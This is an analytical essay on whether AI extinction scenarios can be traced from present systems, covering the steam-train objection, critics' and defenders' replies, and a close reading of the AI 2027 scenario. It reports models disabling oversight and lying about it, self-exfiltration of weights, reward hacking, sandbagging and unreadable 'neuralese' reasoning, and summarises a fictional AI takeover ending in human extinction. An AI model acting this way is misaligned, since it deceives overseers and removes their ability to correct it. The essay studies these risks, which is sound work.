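# Can AI extinction scenarios be traced step by step from present-day systems? The "light-speed steam train" objection and the attempts to answer it

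## What an extinction scenario has to explain

An AI extinction scenario is a story or argument that ends with artificial intelligence causing the death of all humans. The underlying worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener wrote about machines that people might fail to control. The topic became mainstream in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it.

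*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributors, says that some researchers find human extinction from AI plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A common complaint among the doubters is that extinction scenarios leave out the steps between present-day systems and the outcome, as if someone had looked at a steam train and planned for a crash at the speed of light. Judging that complaint requires knowing what a complete scenario would contain.

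### Three outcomes that people confuse

Extinction means that no living human remains. Existential catastrophe is a wider term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) to anything that would end Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently wreck its potential. Human extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it and later loses what it had gained. Bostrom also reported that people who had studied the matter typically put total existential risk at 10 to 20 per cent for this century. That figure covers all causes and all four classes, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

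In the AI debate, disempowerment is the outcome most often called by the same name as extinction. Humans lose the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not they die. When the loss is permanent, it counts as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people could stay numerous and prosperous throughout. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), sufficient disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, without AI gaining it.

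Both sides use these terms imprecisely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that Bengio used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article, and that Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who thinks the worry is overblown, was similarly imprecise. They use "existential risk" to mean mainly extinction, which is simple but leaves no clear term for disempowerment. Even "omnicide" can allow for survivors, since Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use it for events that kill all or almost all humans.

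"Almost all" is a different claim. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million survivors, living in different places and depending to different degrees on power grids and supply chains. Sienicki and Sienicki make this gap explicit with a conditional probability. Let F be some AI-caused disaster and Q the probability that humans avoid extinction given F. Then:

P(extinction by way of F) = P(F) × (1 − Q)

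They give no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that the disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and that humans would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving it as a species. The chance of extinction by that path is then 0.5 per cent, so giving the risk of extinction as 10 per cent would overstate it by a factor of twenty.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks, including persuasion and planning. An agent is an AI system that not only answers questions but also uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as writing files or using websites.

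Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. In an example described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Aims" here is shorthand for a pattern in what a system does and implies nothing about consciousness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes in its glossary that current alignment work mostly concerns behaviour.

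Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. I. J. Good described it in 1965. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a "fast" takeoff lasts months or less. The speed matters because several years with roughly human-level systems would give people time to test safeguards and repair the ones that fail.

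### Endpoint and route

People use "argument for AI extinction" to refer to two different kinds of claim. One is that we would lose if a misaligned superintelligence existed. The other is an account of how today's systems would lead to that outcome.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues mainly about the endpoint. MIRI's *The Problem* compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. A human playing Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. MIRI's researchers think the outcome of a superintelligence with the wrong goals is predictable in the same way, because more resources and fewer rivals would help it achieve nearly any goal. They acknowledge that nobody can predict the specifics.

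Even if they are right, their claim is conditional, so less follows from it about the actual world than it seems. We can calculate from physics what an asteroid 100 kilometres across would do to the Earth, whether or not one is on its way. To learn whether one is, someone has to find it and compute its orbit. Similarly, an endpoint argument about superintelligence can be sound without any account of the route there from present-day systems. The Stockfish example needs no such account because the program already exists and the players have agreed to play.

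The missing route does not refute the endpoint either. Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that routes are hard to supply even if the danger is real, because any path to extinction that a human can spell out in detail does not require superhuman intelligence. A scenario about superintelligence must therefore either stay vague at the decisive point or describe something a lesser mind could do. Nielsen adds that this difficulty exists whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney", so it excuses the missing steps without supplying them.

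Some authors have tried to fill the gap anyway. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios mainly to answer what they call the ever-present "but how?" questions in AI policy debates. Researchers who are not hostile critics also want more detail. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

A step-by-step extinction scenario has to start from present-day systems, which here means those that exist as of December 2026. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents reliably completed some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that at least 700 million people used such systems every week. Those levels are already out of date. Agents working alone or in large teams now often finish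 software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and more than a billion people use AI. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and their methods for aligning and monitoring all of these models remain imperfect. All of these systems still fall short of superintelligence as defined above.

### Five steps and three grades

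According to Bengio and colleagues, humans would lose control of an AI system only if it had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity to do so. These conditions correspond to the first three steps of an extinction scenario: capability growth, harmful aims, and deployment and access. For the remaining two steps, the scenario must explain why people fail to stop the system and what then kills everyone.

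An author can support some steps better than others. A step is observed if people have seen it happen in a real system under conditions like those in the scenario. It is argued if the author infers it from what came before, using reasons a critic could dispute. It is assumed if the author states it without evidence or argument, though it may still be true.

Nuclear power went through all three. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, at about half a watt. Engineers could argue that a large reactor would be dangerous before anyone had built one, because the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, at first some 6 or 7 per cent of full power, and a big core without cooling will melt. In 1952 fuel did melt, in the NRX research reactor at Chalk River in Canada, so that step had now been observed. But in its worst case, the US Atomic Energy Commission's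 1957 study of major power plant accidents still assumed that half of the reactor's fission products had reached the open air, and calculated the resulting deaths, about 3,400. At Three Mile Island in 1979 roughly half of a core melted, and the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity in. The large release came at Chernobyl in 1986, from a reactor that had no full containment building. The melting at Chalk River was therefore not proof of the whole sequence, because a large release also depended on the building.

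For AI, the grades look like this:

| Step | Argued | Observed | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | The author gives reasons why known methods lead to the abilities in the story | Researchers have measured those abilities in existing systems | The abilities arrive on a date, without a cause |
| Harmful aims | The author explains how training produces aims that conflict with human survival | Systems act on such aims in ordinary use | The AI turns hostile because the plot requires it |
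| Deployment and access | The author explains who grants which permissions, and why | Firms or governments have granted comparable permissions | The AI already runs the laboratory or the army when the story opens |
| Failure to stop the system | The author explains why detection, shutdown and outside intervention all fall short | People have tried to stop a comparable system and failed | Nobody notices, or nobody acts |
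| Killing everyone | The author gives a mechanism that reaches scattered survivors | Only parts of a mechanism can qualify | Extinction follows from "takeover" without further comment |

Capability growth is the easiest step to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete on its own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend to superintelligence requires an argument, because the abilities in most scenarios are well beyond those measured so far.

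Whether harmful aims have been observed depends largely on how strictly one defines "observed". In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs"; the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of this general kind on whether each test measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. No study scored high on the last criterion. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality of the evidence and not a probability.

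The studies covered models up to mid-2025, so the verdict sets a minimum for the evidence and is a poor guide to current systems. It also depends on the standard of evidence applied. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible" because the study with the soundest method found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it but could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Bengio and colleagues looked at evaluations in which models remarked that they might be under test, and concluded that leading models were starting to show situational awareness reliably. Even on the generous reading, the laboratory results establish only misbehaviour, and the further claim that a future system would hold to an aim incompatible with human survival rests on argument.

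On deployment and access, Bengio and colleagues ask how critical the surrounding system is, what channels the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot and an agent with full control of a cloud computing account may use the same model but pose very different risks. Outsiders can often check these details, so an author has little excuse for assuming them.

Critics object most strongly to the claim that people would fail to stop the system. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans would not notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he too was speaking of existential risk, though from malicious use. Blake Richards and colleagues argued more fully in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy ran without them, which would give people many chances to intervene.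 Swoboda and colleagues answer that this underestimates superintelligence, which could probably acquire resources without human help. That answer is reasonable, but only an author who has already argued for superintelligence at the capability step can use it. If a scenario involves weaker machines, the objection stands until someone shows why each intervention would fail. There is little evidence so far. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new server. In separate tests, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

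The remaining step is killing everyone. MIRI suggests that a superintelligence might eliminate people as potential rivals, or build self-replicating machinery so fast that waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months. These mechanisms too presuppose superintelligence, and they rest on argument because nobody could observe the whole step and survive to report it. Sienicki and Sienicki would ask of any mechanism why survival and adaptation fail everywhere, and explaining how governments or markets collapse would not answer this. Nielsen adds that a detailed and convincing recipe for human extinction would itself be dangerous, so a responsible author who had one would keep it private. A reader who finds only a vague sentence at this point therefore cannot tell whether the author is withholding a mechanism or does not have one.

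## The light-speed steam train objection and the replies to it

The steam train image has no known author. The closest match is a joke by a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who mocked people who reason from everyday software to superintelligence by saying that we use wheels all the time, so "sooner or later our kids will be eating steam trains for breakfast". Some people who share the worry about AI make the same complaint. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, thinks the fear should be taken seriously but objects that people jump from a machine much cleverer than humans to one that exterminates them, "as though every step between those two things is self-evident".

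The objection combines four claims: (1) the extrapolation may run into a physical or technical limit; (2) nobody has given a mechanism for the growth; (3) the stages in between would change the technology, its uses and its safety measures; and (4) whoever predicts the disaster has to show how it would come about. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about another, as we can see by putting numbers to the train example.

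### The train in numbers

At the Rainhill trials in 1829, Stephenson's Rocket reached about 30 miles per hour. In 1938 Mallard, a British express locomotive, reached 126 miles per hour, which is still the record for steam. Top speed had grown by a factor of 4.2 in 109 years, doubling about every 53 years. Light travels at about 671 million miles per hour, 5.3 million times as fast as Mallard. A forecaster in 1938 who expected the trend to continue would have predicted a light-speed train after a little over 22 more doublings, or just under 1,200 years.

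That forecast depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the same two speeds puts the light-speed train about 760 million years away. The exponential was fairly accurate for a while. It gives a speed of 312 miles per hour for 2007, while the straight line gives 187, and a French TGV reached 357 on a test run that year. But the TGV ran on electricity, a different technology that continued the trend after progress in steam trains had stalled.

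Physics rules out the end of the curve, because accelerating anything with mass to the speed of light would take infinite energy. It does not rule out 90 per cent of the speed of light. A train of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At 90% of the speed of light (γ ≈ 2.29), a 100-tonne train would have about 1.2 × 10²² joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 2.8 million megatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, yielded about 50 megatons. Someone in 1829 could have warned correctly that a train at that speed would devastate whatever it hit, but they would have had no reason to expect such a train.

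The same calculation is more useful for judging the route to such a train. A single train would need nearly twenty years of the world's present energy consumption, so anyone who expects one has to explain where that energy would come from and how it would get on board.

### Does intelligence have a light speed?

Jerry Kaplan, an AI veteran who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that self-improvement in AI cannot run away because improvement has limits. He gives the example of a programmer who cuts the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second. No browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it.

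Kaplan is surely right that nothing improves for ever, but his browser has become a hundred times faster and could still save another tenth of a second. An extinction scenario needs only enough intelligence to defeat humans, and the browser example gives no reason to think the limit is close to our level. Kaplan also holds that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty. That makes it as hard to say that machine intelligence will level off below ours as to say that it will exceed ours. One reader asked whether he denied that the technology was getting better at programming and mathematics, which is the part that matters.

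Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame, raises a better version of this doubt. The futurist Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on the exponential growth of transistor density, and Howard asks whether AI has a measure of "sophistication" that one could plot on a graph. For trains, speed in miles per hour is such a measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is the length of task that an agent can finish, but that only measures performance on tasks that researchers can set and score. A system could improve at those for a long time without becoming able to defeat a government.

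Readers of the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have argued about whether the ceiling on intelligence is close to the human level. One observed that Aristotle, Euler, Gauss and Einstein all seem to have had roughly similar ability, even though the number of potential geniuses grew enormously between Aristotle's time and Einstein's, which suggests a limit. Another replied that this limit is specific to humans, whose heads have to fit through the pelvis at birth. The first reader largely agreed, and suggested that proponents should argue from the hardware instead, because the number of transistors that fit inside a building can still grow far beyond today's. This seems right to me as a matter of physics, since the fastest nerve signals travel at around 270 miles per hour, while signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

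As evidence against a ceiling at the human level, MIRI notes that AI in the board game Go went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. This shows that the best human performance can be an arbitrary point on the scale of possible performance. It cannot establish much about running a war or an economy, because Go has fixed rules and an instant, unambiguous result.

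A safety researcher made the more general reply, which is based on the human brain, in a comment under the computer scientist Cal Newport's essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* The brain works by algorithms that nobody has yet discovered but that are "not magic". Once someone puts those algorithms on chips, they can run faster and on a larger scale, which the researcher thinks would amount to superintelligence even if no AI ever improved itself. The claim about limits is therefore much weaker against superintelligence than against a light-speed train, because humans already have general intelligence and no existing train moves at the speed of light.

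Another commenter objected that mind reading should also be possible, since thoughts are physical, yet we seem nowhere near it. This is a fair objection, but it is no longer about limits, because the commenter accepts that the technology can exist and is asking how anyone would build it.

### Newport's Tyrannosaurus

Newport had listened to Ezra Klein interview Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. Newport was astonished that Yudkowsky never explained how people would build superintelligent machines and went straight to why the machines would be dangerous. He compares this to an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker expected anyone to clone one, and would laugh at an answer that amounted to "genetics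 is moving fast".

Newport traces this to a change in how people worried about rogue AI talked after ChatGPT. For years they had asked what would happen *if* someone built a superintelligence, and then they began to ask what would happen *when* someone did. Newport thinks excitement led them to make this change without the argument it needed. When pressed to explain how a superintelligence would come about, they cite recursive self-improvement, which he considers a way to avoid explaining anything.

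Part of his evidence was that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demos, which is no longer true. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he still considered superintelligence many key innovations away, if it is possible at all. His demand for a mechanism still applies despite the progress in coding, because a system can write most of a company's software without being able to invent a better kind of mind.

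The safety researcher who commented on the earlier essay partly agrees with Newport. The researcher doubts that large language models lead to superintelligence and does not expect it within five years, but argued that Newport has to pick a position. If he thinks superintelligence is impossible, he has to account for the human brain. If he is overwhelmingly confident that it is more than twenty years away, he is claiming to know more than the field does, because even prominent sceptics of language models, such as François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, find it plausible within that time. And if he thinks it might arrive within twenty years, he should not be puzzled that people discuss it, since they plan that far ahead for pensions and infrastructure.

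The researcher then corrected the analogy by imagining that tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. In this version, almost everyone agrees that the cloning will eventually work, with optimists expecting it in five years and sceptics in fifteen, and several founders of the field warn that the animal could cause human extinction. It would then be sensible to spend an hour on a talk about fences.

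The repaired version is much closer to the situation in AI. Newport's original also has an unnecessary flaw, because cloning a Tyrannosaurus faces a known obstacle and nobody has found a comparable one for superintelligence. Morten Allentoft and colleagues estimated in 2012, from the bones of extinct moa, that DNA in bone has a half-life of about 521 years, and the last Tyrannosaurus died 66 million years ago.

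Yet money and expert agreement don't supply a mechanism either. Nuclear fusion has had large budgets and expert confidence since the 1950s, and the sun proves that it is possible, but no power station sells electricity from it. A commenter on Newport's essay brought up fusion for this reason. The brain and the budgets are good reasons to take superintelligence seriously, but they give little basis for predicting when it might arrive. The researcher's own estimate is roughly even odds within twenty years, with anything from 20 to 80 per cent counting as reasonable. That estimate comes from the spread of expert opinion, not from knowing what the missing inventions are.

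### What happens on the way

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs a company called AMI Labs, makes a similar comparison with aircraft instead of trains. He has used it for years, with different dates. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* records a version in which worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. TechSpot quotes a version set in 1930. In 2024 he chose 1925 and imagined someone demanding urgent control of aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across the oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

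In all of these the engine does not exist yet, so nobody can make it safe. But the gap is shorter than it sounds. Two men had flown the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, and Frank Whittle applied for his turbojet patent in January 1930. Someone thinking about ocean-crossing airliners in 1925 would have been about three decades early, which is long by engineering standards but not for a government.

LeCun makes a different point in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He imagines someone in 1960 proposing to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and send it off without a test. That would be stupid, he says, and people do not develop technology that way. Airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning. He adds that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up. This is a good warning about scenarios in general, because how easily people can imagine a failure is no guide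 to how often it happens.

The history of transport mostly supports him. An engineer who tried to design brakes for a TGV in 1829 would have wasted the effort, and both trains and airliners were made safer in response to accidents. In 1889 carriages of an excursion train ran away down a hill near Armagh and killed about 80 people. Within three months Parliament passed a law that let the government require automatic brakes on passenger trains. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators submerged a Comet fuselage in a tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal cracked from fatigue, and manufacturers used the findings to build later airliners.

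After the Armagh rail disaster and the Comet airliner crashes, people were left to investigate what went wrong. LeCun thinks this will also be true of AI, whose mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. Those who expect extinction think the first serious failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it and improve the design. The history of railways and jets cannot settle this disagreement, because no train or plane crash could have wiped out humanity.

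LeCun's confidence also depends on there not being a fast takeoff, because one would leave little time for refinement. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow deployment to provide time for refinement.

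Having plenty of time to make AI safe helps only if someone uses it. LeCun once wrote that the worst that can happen is that engineers fail to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them". A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* pointed out that, taken literally, this puts the risk at zero. Another suggested distinguishing "there is no threat" from "we will see the threat and stop". The second reading is more reasonable, but it is a prediction about what companies and governments will do, and good engineering does not guarantee that they will stop. LeCun does not seem troubled by the difference. His view as of October 2026 is in the title of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

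Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the least worried of these comparisons in 2015, when he said that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that working on the problem now is pointless, not that it could never arise. His comparison suits problems that develop slowly and visibly. Mars would have a settlement of a hundred people long before it was crowded, and the settlers would have generations to notice the problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe on arrival. The two disagree about whether the danger would build up slowly after people arrived or begin immediately.

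### Rutherford and Szilard

When experts dismiss a technology because they know of no mechanism for it, people who worry about AI often cite the history of nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed when he read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, by his own account while crossing a street in Bloomsbury, he thought of a way to get that power. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could release two more. Eighty such doublings turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction of this kind nine years later.

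Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms one by one, and he was right that this uses far more energy than it yields. Szilard had a precise mechanism, but for five years he did not know which element would make it work. He wrongly suspected beryllium and later indium. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, that there was no longer any point in keeping it. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the evidence that neutrons split uranium. A few weeks later, Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

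The example is also selective, since we remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be so wrong. John Cockcroft, who had split the atom in Rutherford's laboratory, announced in January 1958 that he was 90 per cent certain that a British machine called ZETA had achieved fusion. Within months, his colleagues found that the neutrons came from something else. Few people tell that story to show that experts are too optimistic, or retell the many cases in which an expert correctly dismissed an idea as moonshine. To estimate the probability that an expert's dismissal is wrong, one would have to collect dismissals without knowing how they turned out and then count how many were wrong.

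The example does refute the inference from "nobody knows how to do this" to "nobody will do it soon". This is still useful, because the Tyrannosaurus comparison can lead readers to make that inference. But the example does not show that something is coming because an eminent person has dismissed it.

### Who has to show the route

In 1936, before anyone had found the missing element, Szilard assigned his patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret. This precaution required little of him, so a speculative mechanism was enough to justify it.

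Newport and the safety researcher disagree about the burden of proof. Newport compares worrying about AI extinction to worrying about paddocks for cloned dinosaurs, and says he will start when someone convinces him that such dinosaurs are close. The safety researcher replies that nobody applies this standard elsewhere. People move a heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire, and governments plan for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan without proof that it will happen within twenty years. The heater is a poor parallel because curtain fires are common and well understood. Taiwan is a better one because the invasion would be unprecedented, though military planners can at least count the ships available for it.

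Both sides have a point, because they are defending different conclusions. Someone who says that AI *will* kill everyone has to show a route to extinction, or at least why every route leads there, while someone who says that the possibility deserves research has to show only that it is not negligible. Policies that would impose large losses need a case somewhere in between. Another commenter under Newport's essay accepts that a true superintelligence would probably cause extinction, and favours a global ban on building one, since this would take away nothing that people already have. But the commenter rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's call to stop building stronger language models, which would impose real losses to prevent a danger that many experts consider unlikely at the next upgrade. Kaplan's essay for Persuasion argues that this compromise is hard to enforce, because no test separates research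 on superintelligence from the rest of AI research, and an effective ban on one would have to cover the other. If he is right, banning only superintelligence is not an option, and supporters of a ban need a stronger case because it would impose losses too.

Sometimes scientists can meet the burden of proof by calculation. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI risk, begins with the physicists at Los Alamos, who asked before the first atomic test whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and helium, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, and if that heat ignited more nitrogen, the reaction would spread. Although nobody had seen this happen, the physicists worked out whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could do this because they understood the laws involved.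 No comparable equations exist for the behaviour of advanced AI, so neither proponents of the extinction scenarios nor their critics can show by calculation that it would be catastrophic or safe.

Experiments can do part of the job instead. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not relying on such evidence. Their argument concerns what existing training methods produce, so one would expect them to support it with failures in existing models. In the chapter that carries the main argument, they offer a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and a longer series of vignettes about an imaginary AI company. The criticism is fair for claims about present methods, since people can look for the consequences in present systems. Claims about abilities that no system has yet are harder to test this way.

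The replies to Newport address only capability growth, the first of the five steps. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, the spending shows that people want to build it, and it is prudent to plan for their success. The philosopher John Hawthorne, writing with colleagues in *Philosophy of AI*, divides the argument for existential risk into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The light-speed train and the Tyrannosaurus are objections to the first premise, so answering them does not address the second.

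Kornetzke sees the gap at this step, because a superintelligence that regarded humans as a threat could negotiate with them, deter them, make itself indispensable or leave for the asteroids instead of exterminating them. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, also grants that superintelligence is possible in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh argues that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs to how humanity is killed. They assume that the cleverer player is bound to win, as if the physical world were a chessboard, and ignore how long it takes to haul material across the globe. Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, in which the machines take until 2030 to wipe out humanity.

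## The AI 2027 scenario, from existing models to human extinction

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed attempts to supply the missing steps. The scenario follows a fictional company month by month, from the coding agents of 2025 to human extinction in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the team's text to make it readable.

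The group wrote *AI 2027* because they thought very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. They started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. This method is suited to answering the steam train objection because each stage has to follow from the one before it. It can't make the whole scenario likely, since a story with this many stages is less probable than any one of them.

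### From coding agents to Consensus-1

In AI 2027, the agents of 2025 can order a burrito or fix a bug but often bungle the job. The leading American company, called OpenBrain, trains its models above all to speed up AI research. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress (better training methods) 50 per cent faster, so OpenBrain does in one week what would take a week and a half without AI. Algorithmic progress accounts for about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress makes AI as a whole advance only about five times as fast.

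| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because extra programmers bring diminishing returns and there is not enough computing power for all the experiments they could run.

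Two inventions make Agent-3 possible. In the first, the model thinks about a problem for a long time, OpenBrain trains a successor to reach the same answer quickly, and the cycle repeats. In the second, called "neuralese", the model stops reasoning in words and instead feeds its internal numbers straight back into itself. AI 2027 estimates that this could pass along over 1,000 times more information than a written word fragment, which carries about 17 bits. Neuralese makes the model cleverer, but researchers can no longer read its reasoning.

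China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, so OpenBrain has a rival close behind when its own systems begin to go wrong. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for success at difficult tasks, but for honesty only where the graders could check it. Agent-4 treats OpenBrain's rules roughly as a chief executive treats regulations, and it plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company.

OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this in September. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the system had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect it thinking about deception and takeover, though these probes are known for false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4. Their opponents point out that the evidence is circumstantial and that the Chinese company is two months behind. In October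 someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

The story splits into two endings at this vote. In the "slowdown" ending, written second, humans remain in control. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 in November, and by the end of 2027 the AI is superintelligent. Officials come to depend on its advice. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries create special economic zones in which AI plans the factories, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them. Consensus-1 serves only the aims of the AIs that designed it, though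 people believe it will serve everyone.

For a while life is very good, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons to take the land that people still occupy, and its drones kill the survivors.

### Five steps of very different length

The authors support the early steps far better than the last one. The lengths below are rough and include the explanatory boxes.

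| Step | Support in *AI 2027* | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Quantified and argued, with dates, speed-ups and two forecasting models | 5,000 words |
| Harmful aims | Argued from how training works, without figures | 4,000 words |
| Deployment and access | Argued from competition with China, with figures for the robots | 2,500 words |
| Failure to stop the system | Argued up to the committee's vote, largely assumed after it | 2,000 words |
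| Killing everyone | Assumed: the authors assert it in two sentences | 55 words |

AI 2027 explains its AI systems' harmful aims more carefully than critics tend to acknowledge. It says that the literature contains no consensus on what goals such systems would have, and it offers one hypothesis to make the scenario concrete. Researchers had already observed behavior resembling part of this account in 2025. During one of OpenAI's training runs, models cheated the grading system to get higher scores, and researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. This is evidence that training can reward cheating, but the claim that a system would conspire against its makers for months goes much further.

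It also matters that the researchers at OpenAI could read the model's reasoning. AI 2027 concedes that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". It reports no known case, at the time of writing, of a leading company putting neuralese, reasoning that isn't written out as text, into its main models. It suggests substitutes, such as models that learn to pass each other hidden messages in harmless-looking text. Still, whether researchers can read what the models are thinking is a useful sign of whether the world is following this route.

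The committee's vote is the other turning point. AI 2027 explains the vote by the rival being two months behind, but gives no probability for it, and two changed votes would have produced a majority for stopping. After the vote, the humans face an AI cleverer than they are, which raises Nielsen's dilemma that a scenario must either be vague or describe something a lesser mind could do. AI 2027 deliberately takes the second option and has Agent-5 win by ordinary lobbying. It says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist.

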